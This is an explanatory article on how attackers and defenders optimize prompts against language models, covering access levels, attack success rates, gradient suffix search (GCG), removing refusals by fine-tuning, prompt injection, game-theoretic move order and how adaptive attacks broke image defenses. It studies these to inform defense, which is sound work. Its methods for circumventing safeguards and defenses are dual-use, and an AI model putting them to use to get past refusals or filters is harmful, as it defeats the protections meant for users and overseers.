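# Who Wins When Attackers and Defenders Both Optimize Prompts: The Role of Access to the Language Model

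## What attackers and defenders can see and change

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, but certain wordings can sometimes get past the refusals. People who want the refused answers look for these wordings, and so do researchers who hope to find them first. Since 2023 much of this searching has been automatic, with one program proposing prompts and another scoring the results. Defenders also search for instructions to place around the user's text, numerical adjustments inside the model, or checks on its input and output. How well either search works depends a good deal on what each side can see and change in the model.

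### Inside a language model

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "studying" can be one token or two, "study" and "ing" (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*). Each token becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the model passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. They are set during training and normally stay the same between conversations. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular text. The model then gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The program converts the logits into probabilities, uses them to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

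A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if each of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training. An attacker can leave the weights alone and use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more probable. But the gradient points towards a slightly different embedding, which usually doesn't match any token, so an attacker who can only type has to use real tokens nearby. A defender who runs the model can insert the embedding directly.

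Most products also put a system prompt before the user's words. In it, the developer sets out the model's role and rules. Editing this prompt is much quicker than retraining the model. In June 2026 Anthropic handled weaknesses in child safety largely by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai service, while it worked on a training fix for later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model released that September reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

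### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), represent it as a transformation T. The attacker rewrites a harmful request P, which the model would refuse, as P′ = T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the response to P′ fulfils the intent of P. The judge checks the response against P because P′ may disguise the request beyond recognition.

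A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in data that a model reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. The user is the victim, as when someone asks an assistant to summarize an inbox and one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward private files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which fully or substantially broke all 12 defenses it tested, distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intentions, from injections, which defeat the user's. Jailbreaks mostly aim at harmful content, while injections target particular people's data and accounts, for example by deleting files or sending unauthorized emails.

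### Counting successes

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves. If an attacker seeks answers to 100 harmful requests and gets 40, the ASR is 40%. The ASR is easy to misread because it depends on how many tries each goal gets and on who decides what counts as an answer.

Take the tries first. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, chose 392 because an earlier study had compared its own method's best of 392 responses per goal with a single response from a gradient-based rival, and had reported 89% against 31%. They then ran a cruder experiment. They put 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat,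 an open model from Meta, 50 times each with the randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, with no jailbreak involved. (Some of the requests were mild. One asked for tips on adult dating apps.)

Prompt injection also succeeds more often with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 24 attempts, so either some goals were much harder than others or the repeated attempts resembled one another. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

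The judge matters at least as much. It is usually another language model, and Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey with its own experiments, gave one such judge the same saved responses twice. When the judge received the attacker's rewritten prompt alongside each response, it marked 83–94% as harmful. When it received the original request, it marked 3–18%. Errors can also tilt a comparison between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

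TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example half of all attacks truly succeed on both of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

People also disagree outside the laboratory about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 because some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest held only general, publicly available information. An attack success rate (ASR) is nearly meaningless unless readers know who or what judged the attacks and how many tries were made.

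### What an attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights, and can observe activations and compute gradients. With black-box access including logits, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the scores for all possible next tokens, and so can tell whether a small change in wording made the forbidden answer more likely. With black-box access limited to generation, the attacker sees only the finished text, so a refusal gives little indication of how close the attempt came to succeeding.

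Nasr and colleagues classify attackers by what they can see of the model. Two years earlier, Jain and colleagues had also considered what attackers can see of the defense. The gray-box attacker in Jain and colleagues' scheme has no access to the model's weights or to key parts of the defense, such as the models that detect or moderate suspicious text. They had in mind ChatGPT, whose parameters OpenAI keeps secret, and they treated robustness against white-box attackers as only an aspiration, a view that many specialists in attacks reject.

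Other authors use "gray-box" differently. Hong and colleagues use it for access to limited signals such as token log probabilities, as does *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). Nasr and colleagues call roughly the same access "black-box with logits". *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reserves "black-box" for attackers who see text but no logits. The American standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for a range of access, including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters and one who has the parameters but not the training data. Almost everyone else would call the second attacker white-box.

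"Gray-box" has no official definition. The least confusing convention is to call access black-box whenever the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, with or without probabilities, and white-box only when the attacker knows both the weights and the defense and can compute gradients through them. Gray-box then covers everything in between, such as knowing how a defense works without having its weights, or seeing the loss (the training error) that a provider's fine-tuning service reports.

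### What a defender can see and change

Defenders have access levels too, though papers state them less often. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box defenders, who can filter or modify the model's input and output text, from white-box defenders, who can also retrain the model or monitor its internals while it runs. Of the nine defenses that Hong and colleagues tested, five needed only the text and four the internals.

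The company that trains and hosts a model is a white-box defender. It has the weights and the activations of every conversation, and it controls the system prompt. It can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights but different safeguards. The company can intervene inside the model too. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes an Anthropic plan to limit the earlier Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. The methods included modified prompts and steering vectors, which are adjustments added to the activations. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction.

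An application developer who builds on someone else's model often has only an API, a connection that accepts text and returns text. The defense in *DoubtProbe* (2026) suits this position because it works from the incoming prompt and its own analysis, without access to the target model's activations. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them has full access to the model.

The table crosses the two kinds of access, with one deployment in each cell.

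| | Defender has weights and activations | Defender has only inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box attacker** | Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | A customer's application on Gemini 2.5 Pro, behind Google's proprietary filter Model Armor |
| **Gray-box attacker** | DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek's own service: public weights, private system settings | A hosted chatbot behind Protect AI's downloadable detector |
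| **White-box attacker** | Llama 2 Chat on a downloader's own computer | A Llama model rented through Amazon Bedrock, behind an open-source filter |

In the bottom right cell, the attacker may know more about the model than the developer can observe through the API, because the attacker can download and study the same weights and filter. Where a system falls in the table also depends on what a particular attacker has learned. For example, if the filter Google uses leaked, Google's customers would move down a row without having changed anything.

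### Whoever runs the model can remove the defense

The bottom left cell is also odd because, in a jailbreak of a downloaded model, the attacker is the person running it. A defensive system prompt is no obstacle, since the operator adds that text before the conversation and can leave it out. Trained refusals are only slightly harder to remove. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker with white-box access to an open or leaked model can fine-tune the alignment away by training the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The attacker then doesn't need adversarial prompts. Hong and colleagues list fine-tuning alongside cruder methods, such as editing selected weights or disabling the safety components.

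A prompt-level defense against jailbreaks matters only where the provider runs the model, because there the attacker cannot delete the system prompt or access the weights. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) describes white-box methods, including hostile fine-tuning, as often infeasible against proprietary models. Open weights still matter to hosted services, because an attacker can develop a prompt on a downloaded model and try it on a hosted one. Jain and colleagues note that such prompts transfer easily to models such as ChatGPT.

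None of this applies to prompt injection, where the attacker writes a web page or an email and waits for someone else's assistant to read it. The attacker may know the model's weights, but the copy that reads the text runs on the victim's or a provider's machine, with its training and system prompt intact. Fine-tuning a private copy does not change that one. White-box attacks on injection defenses, which *May I have your Attention?* (2025) studies, are therefore a realistic threat wherever an assistant runs on an open model, and defending against them is worthwhile.

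### Designs, keys and adaptive attacks

The standard practice in cryptography is to assume that the attacker knows a system's design and to rest its security on a key, a small secret that the defender can change. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 required that a military cipher remain secure even if the system fell into enemy hands.

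Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm stays secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A defender may keep a little information secret, but it should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

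Language-model defenses often fall short of this standard. A fixed defensive prompt is easy to replace, but it fails the second condition because attackers can extract system prompts, using attacks that Hong and colleagues catalogue. Model weights are much harder to extract through queries, but replacing them means retraining. A defense called MELON runs an assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a dummy request to summarize in the second run, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. Nasr and colleagues observe that this implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the dummy request. The dummy request therefore serves as a key, but it is part of the published method, where anyone can learn it.

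An adaptive attack is designed or re-optimized against a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts made without reference to the defense, such as a public list of jailbreaks that worked on older models. If a filter rejects improbable strings of tokens, a static attack made of gibberish fails, but an adaptive attacker can add a penalty for improbable text to the search and look for prompts that are both fluent and harmful. Running a well-known attack program on its default settings is not an adaptive attack, however sophisticated the program, because earlier researchers tuned it against earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

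The research institute AI4I (2026) uses "adaptive" more loosely, for attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Such attacks produced nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks in its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. The adaptive attacks respond to the target's answers, but running them doesn't require studying its defenses, so they are a weaker test than an attack designed to beat those defenses.

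Adaptivity is also separate from access. An attacker can adapt without seeing the weights, by reading the paper behind a defense and tuning prompts against the defended system's replies. Replaying an old list of jailbreaks is a static attack, even if the attacker has full access to the weights.

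## The race as an optimization problem, and why the order of moves matters

An attacker who adapts to a defense has to learn from failed attempts, and the model's output probabilities are more useful for this than the wording of its refusal. A program can keep whichever change to the prompt made the forbidden answer more likely, then try further changes. Defenders can use the same probabilities to make that answer less likely.

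### Two losses and a nested objective

Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model answers the prompt x with the text y. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given everything before it. The attacker chooses a compliant answer c and looks for a prompt that minimizes the loss

L_adv(x) = −log p(c | x).

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to answer with c, about 0.7 if the chance of c is 50%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

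A complete forbidden answer is a poor choice of c, because many different answers would serve the attacker and the model may be much more likely to give one of the others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) target only the opening of the reply, where the model agrees and restates the request. A model that has begun this way usually goes on to comply. The restatement matters because a prompt that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make "sure" more likely, without leading to anything harmful.

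So the attacker is optimizing a stand-in for the real goal, and the test of whether the attack worked is often a stand-in too. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "My apologies". This rule can count gibberish as a success, and it counts a full harmful answer as a failure if the answer includes a listed word such as "illegal".

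The defender's loss has the same form. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, take a safe reply r, such as a refusal, and define

L_safe(x) = −log p(r | x).

Their defense is a string of tokens s that the provider attaches to every prompt. To choose it, they put the attacker inside the defender's problem:

minimize L_safe(x′ + s) over s, where x′ is the rewritten request that minimizes L_adv(x′ + s).

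In the inner problem, the jailbreaker finds the most dangerous version of the request for each candidate s, with s already in place. In the outer problem, the defender picks the s that makes a refusal most likely against those worst-case requests. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier defenses had worked only on the outer problem.

The two losses aren't exact opposites. If a model complies 1% of the time, refuses 1% of the time and otherwise goes off topic, both sides have a loss of 4.6. Either side can therefore lower its loss without raising the other's. For their theoretical analysis, Zhou and colleagues replace both losses with a single reward score, which the attacker pushes down and the defender pushes up. The attack success rate (ASR) can also serve as the single score, with the attacker pushing it up and the defender pushing it down, and it is the number people ultimately care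 about.

### Searching over words with gradients

The standard attack on an image classifier, projected gradient descent, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the classifier's error, trims the result back to the allowed range and repeats. This works well because pixel brightness can change in small steps, such as from 120 to 121, and the gradient predicts the effect of such steps quite accurately.

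Text can't be adjusted in small steps, because there are no intermediate values between tokens and swapping one token can change the meaning of everything around it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are also about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 640,000 ways to change a single token in any one of them. As late as 2023, some researchers reported that they couldn't produce reliable attacks on chat models by automatic search.

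Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of token replacements. The program leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens. At each position in the suffix, the gradient gives an estimate of how much every possible replacement would lower L_adv. This estimate is often wrong because it is a linear approximation and replacing a token is a large change. The program therefore draws a random batch of candidates from the most promising replacements and runs the model on each to get its actual loss. It keeps the best candidate and repeats the process. Most of the computation goes into these exact checks.

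An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically, except that it decides in advance which position to change at each step, while GCG considers all positions at once. In a test of making the open chat model Vicuna reproduce a given harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25. Two other optimizers, PEZ and GBDA, which replace the discrete choice of tokens with continuous numbers, succeeded on none. In a separate test, GCG got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

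Computing the gradients requires white-box access to a model, but not necessarily the model being attacked. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed on open models worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% on the Claude of that period. A defender with the weights can run almost the same search on L_safe, as Zhou and colleagues do to find their defensive suffix.

### Why moving last never hurts

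Let f(d, a) be the success rate of attack a against defense d. The defender wants it low and the attacker wants it high. Pick any defense d₀ and any attack a₀. Then

min over d of f(d, a₀) ≤ f(d₀, a₀) ≤ max over a of f(d₀, a).

The first step holds because d₀ is one of the defenses that the minimum ranges over, and the second because a₀ is one of the attacks that the maximum ranges over. The left end doesn't depend on d₀ and the right end doesn't depend on a₀. The inequality therefore still holds for the attack that makes the left end largest and the defense that makes the right end smallest:

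max over a of min over d of f(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of f(d, a).

On the left, the defender answers a known attack. On the right, the attacker answers a known defense. So a defender who moves last and responds as well as possible never does worse than one who commits first. The proof assumes nothing about language models, and it also gives no idea of how much moving last is worth. That depends on the numbers, for example these:

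| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense A** | 0% | 90% |
| **Defense B** | 80% | 10% |

A defender who must commit first should choose B, because the attacker will then use attack 1 and succeed 80% of the time, compared with 90% under A. A defender who sees the attack first can answer attack 1 with A and attack 2 with B, which limits the attacker to a 10% success rate, 70 percentage points lower than when the defender commits first.

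In other games, moving second brings no advantage because one defense is best against every attack. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that this is not true of classifiers in their model, where the attacker alters inputs to a two-class classifier and incurs a small penalty for each alteration. The inequality is then always strict, and no pair of a fixed classifier and a fixed attack is stable. If the defender retrains against the current best attack, a different attack becomes best. An attack that has to work against unknown classifiers is likewise always weaker than one tailored to a particular classifier, which is a mathematical version of the difference between static and adaptive attacks. The proof depends on the penalty, because an attacker who alters everything without penalty, even where it can't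 help, can reach a trivial stalemate with the defender.

### Choosing the defense at random

A defender who has to commit first can still choose between A and B at random. Suppose the defender uses A with probability q for each prompt and B otherwise, and the attacker knows q but not the outcome of the draw. Attack 1 then succeeds 80(1 − q)% of the time and attack 2 succeeds (10 + 80q)% of the time. The defender's best choice is q = 0.4375, where both attacks succeed 45% of the time. That is well below the 80% success rate when the defender always uses B, but well above the 10% when the defender moves second.

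The attacker can randomize too. Tossing a fair coin between the two attacks gives 45% against either defense. Neither side can then improve by changing its odds, and it no longer matters who announces them first. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that this holds in general for attacks on classifiers. When both sides may randomize, moving last gives no advantage over moving first. The proof requires a bounded loss and some continuity conditions, and in some cases the defender can only approach the best mixture. It also assumes that the attacker finds the best response, although Meunier and colleagues note that this is usually NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

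The theorem applies when a player announces only the odds of each move. A defender who sees the actual attack after the coin lands does far better, and would hold the success rate to 5% on average against the attacker's fair coin.

If an attacker who succeeds 45% of the time can make five independent tries, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomized classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. Fixing the random seed removes this weakness, because the same input then always gets the same result. They tested this on randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies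 of an image. The random version's accuracy fell with every repeat, while the fixed-seed version's stayed level.

A fixed seed stops only attackers who repeat the same input. If the defender in the example picks one defense at random and keeps it, an attacker who tries both attacks will succeed at least 80% of the time, whichever defense the defender picked.

Lucas and colleagues also measured how much randomness contributed to three image defenses. It contributed almost nothing to two of them. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to clean it up. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with a single fixed pattern. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning. That is fair, but using a single pattern to protect against repeated attempts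 lowers accuracy by 21 points, which is a large loss. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker facing a very large number of random settings doesn't have to beat each one separately, since an input that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest.

The odds of 0.4375 also assume that attackers use the same attack for every goal, which real attackers don't have to do. Suppose that out of 100 goals, attack 2 beats both defenses on 10. On another 80, attack 2 beats only A and attack 1 beats only B. These figures are consistent with the table. An attacker who chooses separately for each goal will use attack 1 on those 80 goals, because the defender draws B more often, and will win 45 of them on average. Adding the 10 goals where attack 2 beats both defenses gives a success rate of 55%. Even odds would reduce it to 50%, the lowest rate any odds can achieve.

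Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for any two classifiers, the best policy against an attacker who chooses a change for each input is either an even split or no mixing. Mixing helps only if enough inputs are like the 80 contested goals, where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. Their share has to exceed the difference between the two classifiers' error rates under attack. Even then, mixing can't bring the error rate below half that of the weaker classifier. In practice, changes that fool one classifier tend to fool others, so it is hard to make the contested share large.

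Randomization has done worse in experiments than in theory. Pinot and colleagues proved that a defender can improve on any single classifier by mixing it, with suitable probabilities, with a second one that best withstands the optimal attack on the first. The proof applies to an attacker who incurs the small penalty and doesn't randomize. They built such a mixture for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then used a different attack on mixtures built the same way. One mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the earlier kind of attack but 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of a single classifier.

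The earlier attack used the exact odds and followed the gradient of the average loss over both classifiers. This can lead to a compromise that fools neither, even when a change aimed at one would have worked whenever the defender drew that one. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack went through the classifiers in turn, keeping each change only if it didn't raise the mixture's expected accuracy. Against this attack, the defender did best by using the first classifier every time. This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a better mixture exists but not that this training method will find it. Meunier and colleagues, using a different training method and an attack adapted to mixtures, reported gains of a little over one percentage point.

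A single fixed classifier may also do better than a random mixture. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a mixture outperforms every classifier in the set it draws from. It also shows that for any randomized two-class classifier, some deterministic one outperforms it. When the mixture beats its whole set, that deterministic classifier must come from outside the set, so randomizing helps a defender who is limited to the classifiers in the set. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because most of the theory covers only two classes, as Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

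### When the attacker knows how the defense will respond

Many newer defenses are designed to move last. An inference-time defense acts while the model is in use and leaves its weights unchanged. A per-input defense is an inference-time defense that computes a new adjustment for each input, such as a suffix or an embedding. It receives the attacker's prompt before it acts, as did the defender who held the attacker to 10%. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, claimed this "last move advantage" for dent, an image defense that adjusts a classifier as each batch of images arrives to make its predictions more confident.

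But the defender chooses the procedure D in advance, where D(x) is the adjustment it computes for the prompt x. An attacker who knows D can work out D(x) for any prompt before sending it, and will look for the prompt that maximizes f(D(x), x). To this attacker, the procedure and the model together are one larger, fixed model. The defender's real move is therefore the choice of D at deployment, and the attacker moves second.

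Committing to a procedure doesn't by itself cost the defender anything. In the example, the defender could publish the rule "use A against attack 1 and B against attack 2", and the attacker would read it and still get only 10%. More generally, if D always finds the adjustment that minimizes the true success rate, the most an attacker can achieve is

max over x of min over d of f(d, x),

which is exactly what a defender who moves last would concede. An exact procedure aimed at the right objective keeps the whole advantage, even when the attacker knows everything about it.

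Real procedures fall short of this. Let g(x) be the shortfall on the prompt x, the difference between the success rate that D(x) allows and the lowest rate that any available adjustment would have allowed. The attacker is now maximizing

min over d of f(d, x) + g(x).

If g is zero everywhere, the attacker is limited to the first term. Otherwise, the attacker can search for prompts where the shortfall is large. Because the attacker chooses the prompts, a small average shortfall on ordinary prompts, or on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, is weak evidence of safety. A bound on the largest possible shortfall would be much stronger evidence.

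The shortfall comes partly from the objective. When a prompt arrives, the defender can't measure how much harm the answer would do, so it uses a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for the harm. For dent, the proxy is the classifier's uncertainty. For a language model, it may be L_safe, which measures how improbable a refusal is, or the output of a classifier trained to recognize harmful text. Each of these scores can be good even when the harm is high. For example, a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the forbidden answer may do well on L_safe. An attacker who knows the proxy can search for prompts that satisfy it and still get the harmful answer.

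The other source is an unfinished search. A defense that looks for protective tokens faces the same 10^90 combinations as GCG, and it has to search while a user waits for the reply. It will therefore stop early, with a decent adjustment, and an attacker can look for prompts where stopping early leaves the defense far from the best one. Which side can search longer depends partly on how much the computation costs.

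Choosing a defense after reading the prompt can be worse than choosing without reading it, if the defender misidentifies attacks often enough. Suppose the defender in the example recognizes attack 2 with probability r and otherwise mistakes it for attack 1 and uses A. Attack 2 then succeeds (90 − 80r)% of the time. The random mixture allowed 45%, so the defender needs r above 56.25% to improve on it. If r is below 12.5%, even using B for every prompt would be better. The relevant r is the recognition rate when the attacker is trying to disguise attack 2, which may be far lower than the rate on old examples.

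The attacker's task isn't easy either, because L_adv is also a proxy, the attacker's search is also unfinished, and the defense changes with every prompt the attacker considers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, studied this problem for image classifiers that update themselves on the images they receive. The obvious approach is to attack the current classifier, let the defense update on the result, and repeat, but each attack is then designed for a classifier that the defense has already replaced. They had more success attacking all the classifiers from earlier rounds together, reasoning that an attack that fools all of them will probably fool the next one. Against one defense on CIFAR-10, the obvious approach left 54% of images correctly classified and the joint attack left 5.5%.

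The joint attack runs the update as a program and never differentiates through it. Useless or unavailable gradients therefore give a defense no lasting protection if the attacker can run a copy of the procedure. For a defense on a language model, the attacker generally needs the model's weights, or weights similar enough to substitute for them.

A defender can move last by using random numbers drawn after the attacker has committed, because the attacker can't simulate a draw that hasn't happened yet. Chen and colleagues also tested a defense of this kind, which retrains the classifier on each new batch of images. The attacker can still train ten copies of the classifier with other random numbers and target what they have in common. Under this attack, the strongest they tried, the defense classified 54.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 45.3% for ordinary training on attacked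 images. The defender kept some of the advantage of moving last, but had to train a new classifier for every batch.

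## What happened to image-classifier defenses

Retraining the classifier for every batch is one of the few image defenses that still clearly helped against an attack designed to defeat it. Four re-evaluations between 2017 and 2022 covered 41 published defenses, and the reported figures held up for only two. Both were forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked images. Most of the others failed for reasons that had little to do with images, such as a weak test or a gradient that gave the attack no useful direction, and people who defend language models can make the same mistakes.

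### Small changes and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person sees no difference. Researchers limit the size of the change, which they measure with a norm. Each pixel stores its red, green and blue brightness as numbers from 0 to 255. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one of these numbers, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

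Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image within the limit. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and the attacker can make it mislabel 50 of those, its robust accuracy is 40%. A measured value is only an upper bound because a weak attack may miss changes that would have worked, so a high value can reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defense.

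### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their authors believed even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, because the test used a stronger general-purpose attack. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

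One popular defense trained a second neural network to tell natural images from attacked ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this detector caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra "adversarial" class, which scored highest whenever the detector would have flagged the image. They ran their usual attack on this function, targeting any class except "adversarial". The attack succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger than without the detector.

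The same trick failed at first on a detector based on dropout, which runs the network many times with random neurons switched off and rejects an image if the answers disagree. The detector still caught 60% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that the scale of the disagreement score suited their optimizer badly. They replaced the score with the average loss over many fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defense would have seemed fairly good. Dropout forced attackers to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much, though still too little for a person to notice. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten defenses that they hadn't completely broken.

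### Gradients that lead nowhere

Gradient masking occurs when a defense appears robust only because it gives the attacker's optimizer useless gradients. Image changes that fool the classifier still exist, but the usual gradient-based search doesn't find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

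"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three reasons a defense's gradients can be unreliable for an attacker. Rounding and similar operations have a gradient that is zero or undefined. Randomness makes the gradient from a single run unrepresentative. A very long chain of computation can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it extremely large.

For operations without a useful gradient, they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defense passes an image x through a cleaning step g, such as JPEG compression, and gives the result to a classifier f. The attacker then does the following:

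1. Run x through g and f as normal and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through f to get the gradient at the cleaned image g(x).
3. Skip g on the way back, and apply that gradient to x as if g had changed nothing.
4. Repeat with the altered image.

The attacker uses the gradient of f at g(x) in place of the gradient of f(g(x)). This works because the cleaning step g is supposed to leave the image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. Each attack step is slightly wrong and the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

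If g transforms the image more drastically, the attacker needs a smooth function that resembles g. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each brightness value into a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column of a thermometer. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, replacing the sharp jumps with ramps on the backward pass only. This reduced the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 50% or so to 0%.

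Expectation over Transformation (EoT) deals with randomness. If the defense applies a random transformation t to the image, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

which means that the gradient of the average result is the average of the gradients. So the attacker runs the defense several times on the same image with fresh random numbers, averages the gradients and takes one step in that direction. One of the nine defenses resized and padded each image at random. Its authors had dismissed an attack over the full range of random settings as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. EoT brought this down to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

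An attacker can also avoid the defense's gradients with a transfer attack, developing adversarial examples on an undefended model, where gradients work normally, and then submitting them to the defended one. If the defense sits in front of a known classifier, that classifier is the obvious choice. Otherwise the attacker trains a substitute. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on separate images to attack the dropout detector on MNIST, and 90% of the resulting examples transferred.

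Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking. A black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, or an attack that takes a single large step may do better than one that takes many small steps. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Accuracy may also stay well above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit, which means the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

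### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Authors of new defenses took some of this to heart. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses whose authors had tested them against an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses that illustrated different ideas and circumvented every one, using only techniques that other researchers already knew. (Because they didn't pick at random, this is no estimate of how often defenses fail in general.)

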